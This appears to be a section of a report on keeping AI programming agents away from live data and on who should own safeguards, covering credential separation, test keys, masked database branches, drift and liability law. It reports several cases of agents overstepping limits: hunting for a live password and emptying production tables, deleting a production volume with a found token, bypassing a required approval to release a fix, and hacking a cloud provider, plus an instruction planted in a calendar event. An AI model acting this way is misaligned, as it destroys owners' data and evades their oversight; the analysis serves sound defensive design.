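Undoing a bad release takes a different procedure from undoing the agent's work. Rolling back to one of the agent's checkpoints restores the code and the development database but never the production database, as Replit's *Data recovery* explains. Production has its own point-in-time recovery, on by default with a seven-day window. It replaces all the live data with an earlier state, which erases whatever customers have entered since, and the owner can't return to the later state. Restoring to the wrong time can therefore lose more data than a release that dropped a column.

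### Four kinds of separation

Separate databases are one of several barriers that the invoicing company can put between its programming agent and its customers. Each stops something different:

| What the company separates | What this stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A test that empties tables on the agent's own connection | Any command sent over a live connection |
| Credentials | Use of the agent's password or token on live systems | A live password that somebody left within reach |
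| Accounts with the hosting company | A development token, however broad, that deletes live servers or backups | A person's login that covers both accounts |
| Networks | A database connection from a programmer's laptop, even with the right password | Requests to public APIs, and the release process |

Suppose the company separates development from production only by using different databases. A programmer copies the live database password into a file on her laptop to investigate a fault and forgets to delete it. Two months later, she asks the agent to fix a failing database test. The development database rejects the agent's password, so the agent searches the project for one that works, finds the live password and uses it to run a clean-up script. The script empties the live tables, while the development database stays intact.

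A network rule that let only the company's own servers reach the live database would have blocked this connection. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent found a token for the hosting company's public API while working in staging. A token for a separate development account would have had no access to the production volume.

The surest fix is to keep live credentials off any machine where the agent runs. The company stores them in its release system, which uses them only for approved releases. A programmer who needs access logs in and receives a credential that expires after fifteen minutes. If she does this once a week, she holds a live credential about 0.15% of the time, whereas the one in the forgotten file always worked. The real reduction in risk is smaller, because she may well have the agent open while she investigates, so the company also runs the agent in a container, an isolated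 environment that includes the project's files but not the rest of the laptop.

Replit users can create a similar gap by connecting an app to an outside database, because the app's secrets, which the agent can check, then include the connection details. Replit promises that the agent can't modify the Replit-managed production database, but the permissions in those connection details determine whether it can write to an outside one.

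#### An agent that works on the live platform

Separation is harder when the agent's job is to operate the hosting platform. In July 2026 a Railway customer reported that the company's own agent had wiped a production database (denseflux (2026), in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*). Railway's automated reply said the company couldn't restore data after "user-initiated actions", in which it included the agent's actions. The reply didn't dispute the customer's account or explain the cause.

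The two sides also disagreed about backups. The customer thought the cheaper plan didn't include any. According to the reply, it did, but the customer answered with a screenshot that appeared to show otherwise. The public thread doesn't show what the customer asked the agent to do, so it is weak evidence about the agent. It is better evidence about the platform, where no barrier stopped an agent with write access to live systems and the customer had no backup to restore.

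A platform can give its agent a credential for one environment at a time, with development as the default. Only a person could switch the agent to production, for a limited time, through a page that the agent can't operate.

### Test keys and live keys

Agents that build software need to call outside services, such as payment companies, to check that their code works. Many providers issue a test API key for this purpose, alongside the live key that moves real money. The test key connects to a simulated copy of the service, with invented customers and card numbers that never charge anybody.

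The invoicing company offers its own customers' developers the same choice. Its keys start with `key_test_` or `key_live_`, and the key alone decides which data a request reaches. The company considered an `environment` argument on each tool, but a model could set it wrongly or omit it and get the default. A request made with a test key can't reach a live invoice, whatever its arguments. The service also gives test records different identifiers, so a live identifier copied from an email fails in test mode.

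In test mode, `send_invoices` writes the emails to a list that the developer can read instead of delivering them. This matters as much as keeping test data separate from production data. If the test database contained real addresses, an agent would otherwise send real invoices the first time it tried the tool.

The prefix also helps find misplaced keys. An agent builder can scan the project's files for `key_live_` and refuse to start the agent if the scan finds one. Clear labels matter because misleading ones are easy to produce. On Replit, the `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` setting can read `production` in the development workspace because it describes Replit's platform. Replit has to explain that this doesn't mean the workspace uses the production database.

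### Giving the agent realistic copies

An agent that tests against five invented customers will miss faults that depend on thousands of real ones. Copying a whole database for every task used to be slow and expensive. A database branch avoids this because it is a working copy that shares unchanged data with the original, as Railway's backups do. Replit's rollback feature used branches from the database host Neon. Soto explains that to preview an app as it was three days ago, Neon created a branch from the database's state at that time, and anything the preview wrote stayed out of the production database.

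Separate development databases can be quick to create and take up little disk space. fn2's *Forking Postgres in 300ms* describes a system that gives each preview of an app its own disposable PostgreSQL database in about 300 milliseconds. By the developer's own measurement, nine copies running at once took up 454 MB of disk, or about 50 MB each. They would take up more if they changed more data.

Database branches need their own permissions. Actually rolling an app back meant promoting a branch to replace the current database, so an agent that can promote branches can overwrite production with experimental changes. The invoicing company lets its agent create and delete branches of a test database, but only people can promote them.

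A branch also covers only the database, but an agent debugging an app installs packages, edits files and starts programs. *StateFork* (2026), from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes two open-source systems for branching and restoring an agent's whole computing environment.

A branch of live data also holds real people's names, debts and addresses, and the agent will read some of them into its context. The company therefore works from a masked copy, in which software has replaced personal details with invented ones. Each night, a job in the production account makes the copy and masks it before passing it to the development account. If the masking ran in the agent's account, the agent could read the real data before it was masked.

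Masking can hide the faults that the copy is supposed to reveal. Suppose two customers share an email address, and the agent adds a rule that addresses must be unique. If the masking job gives every customer a new address, the rule passes in testing and fails on the live data. The job should always replace a given address with the same invented one, so that duplicates stay duplicates. It should drop free-text notes, because they can mention anybody.

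### When development and production drift apart

Two environments that start out the same gradually diverge, a problem known as drift. In the Replit forum thread *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, one user reported that the development database had 84 tables and the production database had 71, for reasons the user couldn't identify. The user's own scripts were due to add the missing 13, but Replit's publishing screen also offered to make changes, and the user couldn't tell whether pressing "Submit" would alter the live database.

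Some differences between development and production come from the platform. Replit runs production databases on Neon and newer development databases on its own systems. Its *Production Databases* warns that the two differ in storage limits and connection behaviour. For example, Neon requires encrypted connections, which the development database doesn't support. An agent that sees the resulting error in development could "fix" it by turning encryption off everywhere, and the published app could then lose its connection to the production database. Replit advises making the setting depend on the environment.

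Publishing copies tables, columns and row access rules, but not functions or triggers, which are code that the database runs when data changes. If an agent puts the invoicing company's twelve-month rule into a trigger, the rule works in every development test, but a platform that publishes this way would never copy it to production.

Other faults depend on the data already in the database. Adding a required field fails if existing rows have no value for it, and changing a text column to a date fails if one customer's entry reads "end of month". A preview that runs on a copy of the production database with the change applied catches many of these faults. It misses faults that appear only under live traffic, such as when two customers pay at the same instant. A preview with live API keys can also charge cards and email customers, so it should use test keys instead.

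Most of these problems cause failed releases and lost hours, which are less harmful than lost customer records. They also give programmers a reason to go around the barrier. Programmers who can't reproduce a fault in development will want to point the agent at production, and some will paste in a production password with full access if that's the only way. A read replica with masked columns is a safer option, though the agent can still leak whatever it reads.

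### Renaming a column at the invoicing company

The company's agent writes database changes as files, and the release system applies them. The system accepts an agent's file automatically only if every command in it creates a table or adds an optional column. Any other file needs a programmer's approval, including one with a command that the system doesn't recognise, in keeping with the principle of fail-safe defaults.

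To rename `due_date` to `payment_due`, the agent therefore adds the new column and changes the service to write to both. After a trial run on the masked copy, a programmer approves the agent's script for copying the old dates into the new column. In the next release, the service reads from the new column. The old column stays for 45 days, as archived customers do, and then a programmer drops it. If the script contained a mistake, the original dates are still in the live database, so nobody has to restore a backup and lose the payments recorded since it was made.

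## Dividing responsibility between tool providers and agent builders

The invoicing company can rename a column safely because it controls the agent, the database and the release system. When an agent acts through somebody else's service, several organisations could have prevented a mistake, and each can blame another.

### What each party knows and controls

The tool provider knows what a call will do because it wrote the code. It can refuse a call regardless of what the model outputs, and one change to its service protects every caller. When Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, the change covered people, scripts and agents on any host, and none of them had to update anything.

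An agent builder can also protect many people with one change. A host that asks users for confirmation before risky calls covers the tools of every provider they connect, and changing the hosts' defaults would close most of the confirmation gap that Yao and colleagues measured. But this protects only calls that pass through the host, and the provider can't see whether the host asks for confirmation.

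The builder has information that the service doesn't, including the user's request and the other tools in the session. Researchers have shown that an instruction planted in a calendar event can lead an agent to misuse a tool that runs code. The calendar provider and the maker of the code tool each see only their own part of the session, so the Model Context Protocol treats risk as a property of the whole session. The builder also chooses the model and decides which credentials the agent can reach.

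Model developers and users also share responsibility. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists what each party controls. A model developer can train the model to follow instructions, test how it behaves, and tell builders about remaining weaknesses, such as how often it acts without asking for confirmation. But the developer doesn't know which databases the model will operate.

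The user sets the task and its limits, and reads what she approves. The working group suggested judging her by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. She can't be expected to watch an agent constantly, and she can't enforce her own instructions. One member described an agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release its bug fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

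### What the parties have said

After PocketOS lost its database, Crane blamed both Railway and Cursor. He held Cursor to its documentation, which described "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop tool calls affecting production. He argued that instructions in a prompt are only advisory, so enforcement has to happen in the API, the token system and the code that handles deletions. He left the model developer's responsibility for a later article. PocketOS had stored the token in a file the agent could read, but Crane wrote that the company would never have done so if Railway had warned it what the token allowed.

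Railway's reply starts from how its API had always worked, which was to run requests from authenticated callers. Abdelwahab points out that customers' scripts rely on this and that the API handled the agent's request as it would have handled a script's. He accepts that destructive actions should be undoable and that tokens should match the task, but he doesn't adopt Crane's demand for a confirmation that agents can't complete. There's good reason to hesitate, because a customer's script may delete test servers every night when nobody is awake to approve. A 48-hour delay protects that customer without breaking the script.

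An agent using Railway's MCP server can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that an agent can't "go rogue" through the server because the server's tools are predefined.

The MCP specification divides responsibility for limiting damage between servers and hosts but doesn't specify who must make sure the work gets done. It recommends "a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call, but doesn't specify whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host can't pass its question to the user.

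Each side can therefore leave confirmation to the other. As described earlier, the developers of the QGIS server skip it because they expect hosts to ask. Many makers of software kits for building agents expect application developers to add the approval step. Of the 16 kits that Yao and colleagues examined, 12 offer an approval option or a place to insert a check, and none requires approval by default. One database server asks before it drops a database, but goes ahead if the host can't pass on the question. When connected to Cline, LibreChat or OpenAI's agent kit with default settings, it drops the database without asking anyone.

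Customers also disagree. According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want tools to declare more about their risks.

### Two theories about where a safeguard belongs

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) examined where a system should put its functions, using the example of copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet, but a disk fault, a programming error or a crash can still damage the file. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back from its disk and compute a checksum (a short code derived from the contents) to be compared with the original's. If the programs do this, the network's checks only reduce the number of retries.

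The general principle is the end-to-end argument: if a function needs the knowledge of the applications at the two ends, nothing in between can provide it completely. Programmers at MIT relied on checks that covered data travelling between networks. One gateway computer swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while the data was in its memory, where no check covered it. The errors corrupted some of an operating system's source files before anyone noticed.

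In the end-to-end argument, the service is one of the ends, since its database is where the record disappears. The other end is the user who wants the record deleted. The model, the host and any MCP server layered over the API sit between them. So although the argument moves functions towards the application, it doesn't necessarily favour giving them to the agent builder.

On this reading, only the service can guarantee that a record changes at most once. Saltzer and colleagues describe SWALLOW, a storage system that recognised repeated writes from an object's identifier and version number, without help from the network. Only the user can say whether she wanted the change. Checks between the user and the service catch some errors early but can't provide the guarantee, which is why both Railway's dashboard delay and MIT's network checks failed.

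As an exception to the argument, Saltzer and colleagues accept that a network might encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving program from sending out secrets. An agent following planted instructions is such a program, so its builder has good reason to restrict its network access even if every service it uses is well designed.

The other theory comes from the economics of accidents. Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* defines the goal of accident law as reducing the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them, as far as fairness allows. One way to do this is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the next one.

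American courts often judge carelessness with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose cost B was less than the expected loss:

B < P × L

where P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed a different question. A court would ask which party was better placed to compare those costs and act on the result, without doing the calculation itself.

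### Deletion, sending and payment

#### Deletion

Suppose 2,000 businesses connect agents to the invoicing service, and each year one in a hundred loses £3,000 because an agent deletes the wrong customer. The losses total £60,000 a year, but each business expects to lose only £30. If a safeguard would cost each business £200 a year, none of them is careless under Hand's formula for going without one. Suppose the provider could run a restore window for £20,000 a year and recover nine-tenths of the losses, or £54,000. Only the provider's precaution is worth its cost, but a provider that bears none of the losses may never take it.

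The end-to-end argument leads to the same conclusion, because the service holds the data and can restore it no matter how the request arrived. PocketOS could also have easily prevented its loss by removing a token from a file, but Railway was better placed to know what that token could do.

Even with a restore window, the agent builder is responsible for finding out whether the user meant "delete" or "take off the mailing list", because the builder's software talks with the user.

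#### Sending

Who should check outgoing messages depends on how specialised the provider is. An invoicing company knows which customer each invoice belongs to, so it can refuse to email one bakery's invoice to another. A general email provider has only an address and some text, but the agent builder's software has a record of which tool supplied the text and whom the user named. The more general the tool, the more checking falls to the builder. A browser-control tool is an extreme case, since it clicks wherever the model chooses and has no information about what the button does.

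A general email provider can still limit volume better than anyone else because it handles everything an account sends, including messages from several agents at once. It should also report the status of each message accurately. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, notified senders when a message reached the destination computer. Saltzer and colleagues note that this was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message. An email tool that returns "sent" when it has only queued the message creates the same confusion.

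#### Payment

EU payment law already assigns some losses to the party that could have added a check. Under Article 74 of the second Payment Services Directive, a customer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment if her bank didn't require strong authentication, unless she acted fraudulently. Banks can add that check for all their customers, so they are plausibly the party that can prevent these losses at the lowest cost.

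Approval also shifts the loss away from the provider. If the bookkeeper approves £480 on her phone when she meant £48, she has authorised £480. A provider therefore has a financial reason to collect approvals even if nobody reads the requests, so a rule that assigns responsibility based on approval needs minimum standards for what the approval screen shows.

A mistaken deal may also be binding. IMDA's paper cites *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about automated cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure at the exchange. The court held the trades binding because the programmer who wrote the winning side's software hadn't known of any mistake. One judge disagreed and would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen an error. It is unclear which approach a court would take with an AI agent, whose programmer may never have considered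 the choices it makes.

Some payments make sense only together, such as those for the flight and the hotel in the earlier example. An airline can't check whether the hotel is affordable, so the agent builder has to coordinate these payments, with help from providers that let it hold or cancel a booking.

### What the rules require as of December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* says member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December. Older products stay under the old rules, at least until their makers substantially change them. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability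 Directive* (2026) reported draft bills in only about a third of member states.

Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer that integrated or connected it, and a component can be a digital service. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. A builder that bundles a file-storage tool into a consumer agent could therefore be liable together with the tool's maker. Liability is less clear when the user connects the tool herself, because it depends on whether the manufacturer controlled or consented to the connection.

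The directive would have done little for PocketOS. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, property damage or loss of data, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent erased their family photographs might have a claim, but a car rental firm that lost its bookings wouldn't. Businesses still depend on contracts and ordinary negligence law.

The EU AI Act mostly addresses the "providers" who develop an AI system and the "deployers" who use it at work. An invoicing service that only offers tools is normally neither. Article 25 requires the builder of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, and the suppliers of its tools and components to agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will provide. It exempts freely licensed open-source tools. An amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August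 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limits for the builders who use them.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that federal AI legislation in the United States is moving slowly, so for now people who suffer harm mostly have to sue under existing law. One early case suggests that suppliers can be held liable. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday is liable.

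#### Negligence and contracts

A party is liable for negligence if it owed the victim a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. IMDA's working group applied this test to a hypothetical case. Alice tells her personal assistant agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action, then asks it to book a popular class at midnight. The document with her details is offline, so the agent hacks into the cloud company that stores it and exposes other people's files.

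The group found it hard to assign fault. The tool that controlled the browser had worked correctly. Whether its provider should have added safeguards might depend on how the hack was done, for instance whether the agent had used a website already known to be harmful. The cloud company had taken standard security measures. Some members thought an operator's duty to guard against agents might depend on whether it knew that agents were using its systems or wanted them to, and that this could change as agents become common.

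An agent's unpredictability is a limited defense, because courts usually ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. A hosting company knows that deletion loses data, so it would struggle to defend itself by saying it hadn't imagined an agent finding a token. That defense is even weaker if its customers have already reported such losses.

Contracts can settle many of these questions in advance. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that companies still deploy agents under agreements written for passive software. In an example from IMDA's paper, a company's agent buys goods, but staff review the purchases only once a week. The company could negotiate a right to reverse purchases within a week, a contractual version of a restore window.

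Consumers can't negotiate such terms. In IMDA's example, the agent's terms of use make Alice responsible for anything it does, including unexpected actions. If every party in the chain writes a similar clause, the person least able to reduce the risk bears all of it. Singapore and some other countries limit such disclaimers, but the group left open how far the limits should go for agents. It also considered strict liability, which doesn't require fault. Victims wouldn't have to work out whose component failed, but careful companies would face the same liability as careless ones.

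#### Voluntary guidance

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security advice, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks in its 2025 Top 10 for language-model applications. It advises builders to give agents few tools and narrow permissions, and to have the downstream system decide whether to allow an action. It says human approval can be implemented in either the downstream system or the tool, which leaves open who should build it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations have policies for risks from third-party software. Both documents are voluntary, though a court might consult them when deciding what counts as reasonable care.

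### Should services treat agents differently?

If agents make different mistakes from people and scripts, a service could identify them and apply stricter limits. Several methods exist, and they prove different things:

- A program can state its name in a request, but it can state any name.
- A company can sign its agent's requests cryptographically. This proves which company sent them, though not which user wanted them.
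- A service can issue a separate token for each connection. The account owner can see which application holds it and withdraw it without affecting anything else.
- OAuth's token exchange standard, from 2020, lets a token name both the user and the party acting for her, in a field called `act`.

These methods fail when an agent holds an ordinary user token, as the PocketOS agent did. Railway's API couldn't distinguish the agent from a deployment script. An agent that operates a browser where the bookkeeper has logged in looks like the bookkeeper to the service. Blocking clients that act faster than a human would also block legitimate scripts, and it would miss agents that work slowly.

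Strict limits on identified agents could also backfire. If an agent token allows ten deletions a day and a user token allows any number, an impatient builder will ask users for their own tokens. The service can then no longer limit the agent or cut it off separately from the user. Services could also use identification against competitors, for example by admitting only the agents of companies they do business with.

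It's safer to apply the protections to everyone by default and offer more to callers that identify themselves as agents. At the invoicing company, anything deleted can be restored for 45 days, whoever deleted it. An agent connection also provides clearer error messages, previews and an allowance for small refunds, which give builders a reason to use it.

A tool provider can't always apply a new safeguard to every caller at once. For example, customers' older scripts may call an API that sends every invoice matching a filter, and requiring a preview would break their month-end runs. The company can instead set a limit for each existing key, slightly above the largest batch that key has sent before, and hold anything larger until the account owner approves it. A script that normally sends 300 invoices keeps working, but if an agent finds that key and tries to send 4,000, the batch is held for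 the owner's approval.

### Who should own which safeguard

The table below shows how the invoicing company divides responsibility. Where a safeguard needs two parties, it lists the one that has to act first or can't be replaced, and the last column describes what the other party does.

| Safeguard | Best placed | Reason | What others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring deleted or overwritten data | Tool provider | It holds the data, and the protection works for any caller | Account owner keeps a backup with another company |
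| Carrying out a repeated request only once | Tool provider | Only the service can reserve a key before it acts | Builder's software reuses the same key |
| Refusing changes based on old records | Tool provider | It can compare versions and save in one step | Builder passes on the version the agent read |
| Capping volume and spending | Tool provider | It sees all requests from an account, across every agent | Account owner sets the amounts |
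| Narrow, expiring tokens | Tool provider | Nobody can choose a scope that doesn't exist | Account owner chooses the narrowest one |
| Declaring effects and writing error messages | Tool provider | It has the code and can test it | Host acts on the declarations it trusts |
| Proof that a person approved a payment | Payment provider | It can bind the approval to the payee and the amount | User checks both |
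| Asking what an ambiguous request means | Agent builder | Its software has the conversation | Provider returns enough detail to tell records apart |
| Limiting dangerous combinations of tools | Agent builder | No single provider sees the whole session | Providers declare which tools reach outside parties |
| Coordinating steps across several services | Agent builder | Each service sees only its own step | Providers offer holds and cancellations |
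| Keeping live credentials away from the agent | Agent builder | It decides what the agent's environment contains | Account owner doesn't leave tokens in files |
| Stopping when blocked, and resisting planted instructions | Model developer | Only training changes this for every task | Providers and builders assume it will sometimes fail |
| Disclosing known weaknesses of the model | Model developer | It sees test results that nobody else has | Builder tests the model on its own tasks |
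| Deciding what should happen | User | Nobody else knows what she wants | Builder and provider show her the effect in plain words |
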